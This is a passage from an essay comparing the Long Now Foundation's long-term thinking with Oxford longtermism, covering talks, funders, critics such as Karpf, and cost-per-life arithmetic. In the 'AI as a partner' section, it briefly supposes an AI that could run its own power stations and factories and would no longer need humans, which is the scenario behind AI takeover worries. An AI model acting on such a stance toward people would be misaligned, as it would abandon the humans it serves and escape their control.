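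The Boston group returned to the subject in May 2026 with a debate between Hughes, who cofounded the technology-ethics institute with Bostrom, and the philosopher Nir Eisikovits. According to Long Now Boston's summary, *AI and existential risk* (2026), Hughes argued that AI might end the human race. He said a tool as powerful as a nuclear weapon is dangerous in anyone's hands, whether or not it ever becomes conscious. Eisikovits replied that believers in doom overrate intelligence as a source of worldly success and forget how many steps that could fail lie between a capable model and a ruined world. He would spend 99 of every 100 minutes of worry on nuclear weapons. Both were more interested in the slow erosion of ordinary life as students stop writing and people come to prefer a machine's company.

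There is much less evidence of shared money or staff. On its *Talks* page, the Long Now Foundation thanks its board, its members, several individual donors, the Jackson Square Partners Foundation and the John Templeton Foundation. An older list of seminar sponsors is longer, but neither list includes Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder in effective altruism. Such lists leave out small donors and give little information about who paid for other projects. Samo Burja, a Long Now research fellow who studies how institutions last, appeared with Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in the Foresight Institute podcast *Space, Neurotech & The Far History & Future*, but a joint appearance doesn't show that their organizations shared staff.

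Audiences overlapped more easily. Tyler Cowen interviewed Brand and MacAskill for his podcast within a few months of each other in 2022. Brockman's *Possible Minds* includes essays by Hillis and by Jaan Tallinn, who cofounded Rees's Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. A listener or reader could easily have picked up both ways of thinking about the future without either group having learned from the other.

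### AI as a partner

AI takes up far more of Long Now's recent programme. By the counting rule above, it was the main subject of five of the twelve talks that the foundation released from March 2025 to March 2026, and extinction was the main subject of none. K Allado-McDowell talked about making art with neural networks, and Kim Carson about AI as an aid to creativity. Kate Crawford criticised technologies that extract more than they regenerate. The philosopher Benjamin Bratton called it "the happiest news possible" that the evolution of intelligence does not peak with humans. Before agreeing, a longtermist would want to know what post-human minds valued and how well their lives went.

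Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, gave a more developed reason for optimism in 2025. He holds that living things have always computed, through DNA, RNA and proteins, and that they have repeatedly combined into larger wholes. He argues that humans and their technologies are combining in the same way, each helping to create the other. The foundation booked him again for 22 October 2026, with the writer Baratunde Thurston. It announced their event, *On Interdependence*, as a discussion of how cooperation, rather than dominance, will shape our survival over the next 10,000 years (Thurston and Agüera y Arcas, 2026).

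The biological history is a reason to think AI and people could thrive together, but partnerships in nature tend to last only while each side needs the other. Vinge's hope that machines would keep us as a backup had the same weakness, because it depended on the machines needing us. An AI that could run its own power stations and factories might have no further use for us, which is the case that worries people who study AI takeover.

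On the day of that talk, the foundation also published *Attention is All You Need*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer deepfates (2026). It opens at a 2025 funeral in a San Francisco warehouse, where a crowd in black mourned Claude 3 Sonnet, a retired AI model. The power failed during the ceremony, and deepfates kept the crowd together by humming until everyone joined in. Deepfates argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can share people's attention, communicate intentions and coordinate action, which is how societies get anything done, and that it will therefore speed up every pace layer at once. If deepfates is right, Brand's 2005 question to Kurzweil, whether anything should remain slow, has become a practical one.

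## How commentators have compared and connected the two since 2020

Long Now's 10,000 years is a short time by longtermist standards. MacAskill's figure of 80 trillion future people over a million years averages 80 million a year. At that rate, 800 billion people would live in the next 10,000 years. That is only 1% of his total, but it is still 100 times the number of people alive today and about eight times the number who have ever lived.

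Future people would therefore heavily outnumber us even over ten thousand years, but this shorter horizon changes which projects look worth funding. With 100 trillion expected future people, the asteroid defence system that Greaves and colleagues imagined would save lives at $400 each. If we count only the next 800 billion people, and assume they will all live if humanity survives this century, the cost rises to $50,000 a life. Malaria bednets would then be the better buy, at about $4,000 a life.

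The case for funding AI safety still holds if the future contains only 800 billion people. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, AI safety funding saves a life for $1, and the smaller future population raises that cost to $125. The result still depends on their guesses about AI risk, but it doesn't require a future longer than the one Long Now already asks people to think about.

Long Now's founders chose to work on a clock and a language archive without making calculations like these. They chose these projects because they expected people who think in millennia to take better care of the world, whatever dangers turn up. Longtermists more often start with a particular danger, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI with the wrong goals, and ask how much a given amount of money would reduce it. Long Now's approach could help with a threat that nobody has foreseen, but it is very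 hard to tell whether it is working. Critics can at least dispute the longtermists' numbers, though the money does little good if longtermists have picked the wrong threat.

The two approaches overlap. In the first chapter of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill lists moral change as a way to improve the long term, alongside work on AI, pandemics and technological stagnation. He also admires Horace and Shakespeare, who predicted that their poems would last for ages. The poems have lasted because each generation copies them, which takes little effort. The Rosetta Disk depends on similar reasoning about cultural continuity, but MacAskill uses the poets only to show that people can aim at the distant future and succeed.

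### The middle of the story or a turning point

Long Now places us halfway through a 20,000-year story. *The Precipice* opens by saying that, if all goes well, "human history is just beginning". Our species is about 200,000 years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more. Ord places humanity on a crumbling ledge beside a cliff, with a long and safe future on the far side if we don't fall. If the foundation is right, this century may be much like others and patient upkeep makes sense, whereas Ord's view implies that what people do in the next few decades could matter more than anything their descendants do in the following thousand years.

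MacAskill's argument that we live in unusual times happens to use a period of 10,000 years. If the world economy grew at 2% a year, which is slower than in recent decades, after 10,000 years it would be 10⁸⁶ times its present size. But there are fewer than 10⁶⁷ atoms within 10,000 light years of Earth, so each atom would have to yield ten million trillion times what the whole world produces now. Growth at today's pace must therefore stop within Long Now's horizon, which makes the present period exceptional. The argument is convincing about growth, but it doesn't show that people living through such a period can steer where it leads.

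### Karpf's family resemblance

In *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, the media scholar Dave Karpf made the comparison that later critics have taken up. Just before the Covid-19 pandemic, he had written an essay calling the Clock a monument to "a profound failure of the imagination" by technology billionaires who were ignoring climate change. In August 2022, while MacAskill was promoting his book, Karpf made the same criticism of longtermism. He granted that Long Now was "very West Coast", while longtermism came from Oxford and Cambridge and added utilitarian arithmetic. But he saw "a certain familial resemblance". In his view, both groups welcome accelerating technology, believe they are living at a turning point in history, depend on very rich men, and give those men an excuse to neglect people who are suffering now.

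Karpf's best evidence about Long Now is a remark Hillis made in 2011, when an interviewer asked how he could justify working on the Clock when he had also cofounded a company to speed up cancer research. Hillis answered that, in the long run, the Clock would "make more difference to more people". He was ranking the two projects by how many people each would eventually help, which is unusually close to longtermist reasoning for a Long Now founder. A longtermist would accept the question and then ask for evidence about the Clock. Karpf objects more simply that he has lost friends and family to cancer and would like a cure soon.

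Karpf's claim that the founders are "tech accelerationists" is less convincing. He means that they think technological change is speeding up, is mostly good and deserves support, and that they see the present as a turning point. The founders did believe that change was speeding up, but they set up Long Now to resist some of the effects. The foundation's mission statement, which The New School reproduces, offers "a counterpoint to today's accelerating culture", and the foundation promotes "slower/better" thinking. According to Noema's *Keeping Time Into The Great Beyond*, Hillis hoped the Clock would counter his colleagues' fixation on faster computers. Karpf is right that the founders are optimists, and Hillis did spend years building fast machines. But people can want new technology and still think society needs something slow to balance it, which is the point of Brand's pace layers.

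The label doesn't fit longtermists any better. Bostrom thought even a small gain in safety would justify a very long delay in settling space. As for turning points, Karpf suspects we are at a fulcrum of history rather than *the* fulcrum. MacAskill largely agrees. In a note to his first chapter, he rejects the idea that we live at the most influential time ever and argues that our time is "merely" an enormously influential one.

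Karpf is also right that both causes have billionaire patrons, but the patrons are mostly different people. Bezos pays for the Clock, whereas Karpf links longtermism to Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. Having the same type of patron may explain why both causes appeal to the rich, but it doesn't show that money, staff or ideas passed between the two causes.

### Who pays for the long view

The "Jackpot" in Karpf's title comes from William Gibson's novels, in which droughts, crop failures and failing antibiotics kill 80% of humanity over several decades. The survivors live among marvellous technology in a half-empty world. Karpf argues that a longtermist could dismiss this, since the population would recover in a century or two, and that rich people who expect to survive might even look forward to it. Karpf worries about what people will tolerate once they accept Parfit's view that extinction is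 far worse than any disaster with survivors.

He would rather discount the future, so that we owe less to people 750 years from now than to people 50 years from now. One of his reasons is that we no longer mourn the victims of the Black Death. This is a weak reason, because we may be able to help people 750 years from now, unlike those victims.

Karpf's answer to MacAskill's example of the broken bottle is better. If a child cuts herself on the glass a century from now, Karpf says, some of the blame falls on everyone who walked past it and on whoever cut the park's budget. Responsibility gradually moves from one person to a society. This is a good argument for lasting institutions of the sort Long Now wants, because they could repair such harms later, but it doesn't apply to extinction, since nobody would be left to repair anything.

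MacAskill responds to the charge of neglect by arguing that helping the future seldom means abandoning the present. He told Publishers Weekly (*Future People Count*, 2022) that he began by giving more than 10% of his income to global health charities and became convinced of longtermism later. In his book, he presents clean energy as the model longtermist project. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills about 3.6 million people a year, so he thinks the health benefits to people alive today are enough to justify a rapid switch. He also told the podcast Clearer Thinking that treating the long term as just "one priority among many" would change society radically, because we now spend almost nothing on it.

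This is a good defence of weak longtermism, but strong longtermism is harder to defend in the same way. If effects on the distant future determine our priorities, poverty relief has to be ranked against other causes by its distant effects, and this kind of reasoning led Beckstead to his conclusion about saving lives in rich countries. Clean energy is also an easy case because it helps everyone, while most budgets force a choice between groups.

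Karpf also complained in 2022 that longtermists were preparing for a general AI that was nowhere near and might never exist. He thought success at chess, Go or writing brought researchers no closer to it. Many people believed that at the time, but later progress has made it look much less plausible. ChatGPT came out three months after he wrote. By December 2026, AI models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Karpf's complaints about AI already in use, such as models trained on racist policing records, did not depend on that forecast.

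### The forerunners longtermists name

Longtermists acknowledge that concern for future generations is older than their movement. In his opening chapter, MacAskill cites the constitution of the Iroquois Confederacy and its "seventh-generation" principle, under which leaders weigh each decision's effect on people seven generations ahead. He praises Thucydides for writing a history meant to last forever. He also tells how Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to invest for up to 200 years. By 1990 the money had grown to almost $5 million in Boston and $2.3 million in Philadelphia.

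Long Now does not appear in the main text of that chapter. One effective altruist has said that the book acknowledges the foundation. If it does so elsewhere, that would show only that MacAskill knew of Long Now by 2022, five years after he proposed the word "longtermism". Longtermists credit other people for their central ideas. Ord has credited the astronomer Carl Sagan in particular for some of the framing of *The Precipice*, and Beckstead thanked Parfit and other Oxford philosophers.

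MacAskill's chapter also contains a good example of evidence of influence. The American founders' views on the separation of powers resemble Polybius's analysis of Roman government from the second century BC. Locke and Montesquieu, who influenced the founders, drew on that analysis, and several of the founders knew Polybius's work themselves. MacAskill doesn't trace a similar path from Thucydides or the Iroquois to Oxford, and doesn't need to, because he cites them as precedents.

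Some effective altruists question whether longtermism has added anything that is new, practical, and not already worth doing for people alive today. They point out that Parfit and Bostrom had argued for preventing extinction long before anyone coined the word "longtermism", and that general appeals to think ahead are ancient. Economic growth and moral progress are also old goals, and their benefits come soon enough that nobody needs a theory about the distant future to want them. A longtermist can answer that a theory may change how much we spend on an old cause without suggesting a new one, as the asteroid example shows.

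The complaint also weakens the case that Long Now is an ancestor of longtermism. If people have urged each other to think about their descendants for centuries, the fact that groups in San Francisco and Oxford both do so is very weak evidence that one learned it from the other.

### Rival family trees

Historians of science call reading later ideas back into earlier ones "precursorism" or, less politely, "precursoritis". A standard example is Pierre Duhem, a French physicist who looked for the origins of modern science in the Middle Ages. A devout Catholic, he found many of his precursors at the University of Paris or in the Church, most strikingly the French bishop Nicole Oresme. The mistake is to start from the later theory, pick out whatever resembles it in earlier work, and assume the earlier author was working toward it. A history of Long Now written this way would treat the Clock as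 an early version of longtermism and leave out the archive of languages, which does not fit.

In *Between Two Clocks*, Díaz Alva (2026) asserts a "direct genealogical thread" from the ideas behind the Clock to longtermism, and describes longtermism as the "crystallisation" of Long Now's outlook into a research programme. In support, Díaz Alva argues that both groups project the uniform clock-time of modern capitalism into the remotest future, as if it were a fact of nature. That may be a fair criticism of both, but it doesn't show that longtermism descends from Long Now. Díaz Alva names no philosopher who took the idea from Brand or Hillis, and Parfit's argument about extinction is older than Long Now.

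In *Deep Time and Microtime*, Kemper (2024) treats the Clock as an example of "longtermist rhetoric" and Bezos's $42 million as a sign that Silicon Valley is embracing longtermism. Bezos made his fortune from one-click shopping and same-day delivery, which is in tension with his paying for a clock that ticks once a year. Noema reports that the philosopher Michelle Bastian pointed out this tension in 2012, when she contrasted the Clock with the "clock of Amazon". Bezos's gift is evidence that he likes very long timescales, but not that he accepts MacAskill's premises.

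Bastian later called this sort of thing "chronowashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Her *Is Long-Term Thinking a Trap?* criticizes long-term thinking in general, using the Clock and a climate novel by Kim Stanley Robinson as examples. Muñoz-Sueiro's *Longtermism*, an entry in a University of Copenhagen glossary, changes her argument slightly by presenting it as a criticism of longtermism. A reader who knows only the glossary could easily conclude that the Clock is a longtermist project.

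Muñoz-Sueiro first heard of longtermism at a gathering of basket weavers in Spain, where a member of the Long Now Foundation gave a talk defending it. The speaker said he had been a member since "02017". His examples included a library of books for future readers, a plan to bring back the woolly mammoth, the Clock, and a party on 6 June 2269 for which he already had a ticket to hand down. None of the examples in the glossary is about pandemics, AI or human extinction. At least in this talk, or in Muñoz-Sueiro's account of it, the new word was being used for Long Now's older interests. Muñoz-Sueiro traces the origins of longtermism itself to a small group of moral philosophers, mostly at Oxford.

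In *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time* (2024), Kessler traces longtermism to Bostrom's philosophy, effective altruism and Silicon Valley discourse, without mentioning Brand or the Long Now Foundation. Kessler starts with the "Californian Ideology", a 1996 name for the Valley's mixture of counterculture and free-market ideas, and cites Fred Turner's history of that world, in which Brand is the central figure. Kessler also discusses Bezos's space company without mentioning the Clock. These omissions don't prove that Long Now had no link to longtermism, since Kessler was not looking for one, but Kessler's account of longtermism's origins does not need one.

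Kessler also gives details that Díaz Alva's claim lacks. Sam Bankman-Fried heard MacAskill speak about effective altruism, went into finance to put it into practice, and later set up a longtermist fund with Beckstead in charge and MacAskill advising on grants. Open Philanthropy, the funder set up by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given $480 million to causes it labelled longtermist. These traceable links between named people show longtermist ideas moving from Oxford into the technology industry, but they don't show where the philosophers got those ideas.

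One of Kessler's main criticisms of longtermists is that they give the future so much weight that the past stops mattering, including the injustices that still affect who is poor. That criticism would be hard to make of Long Now, which takes more interest in the past than most longtermists do and gives it as much attention as the future.

Two popular writers describe many traditions of long-term thinking and don't treat any one of them as the source of the others. In *The Good Ancestor* (2020), Roman Krznaric sets out six ways to "think long", including the medieval cathedral builders' habit of starting work they would never see finished. He draws on Parfit to argue that people have equal worth whenever they are born, but he rejects space settlement as an answer to existential risk and wants humanity to thrive within the limits of one planet. Krznaric's own word for insincere long-term thinking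 is "longwashing". The University of Oslo's *Dangers of Deep Time* mentions it alongside Bastian's term and uses Bezos and the Clock as its example.

Richard Fisher, a BBC journalist, covers religious, scientific, Indigenous and artistic traditions in *The Long View* (2023) and treats longtermism as one outlook among them. In an article for Vox, he wrote that taking the long view "can and should be plural and democratic". Fisher also contributes to the Long Now Foundation's *Ideas* pages. According to Resilience's *A lexicon of time* (2023), he used to call his own outlook "long-termist" but switched to "long-minded" because effective altruists had taken over the first term.
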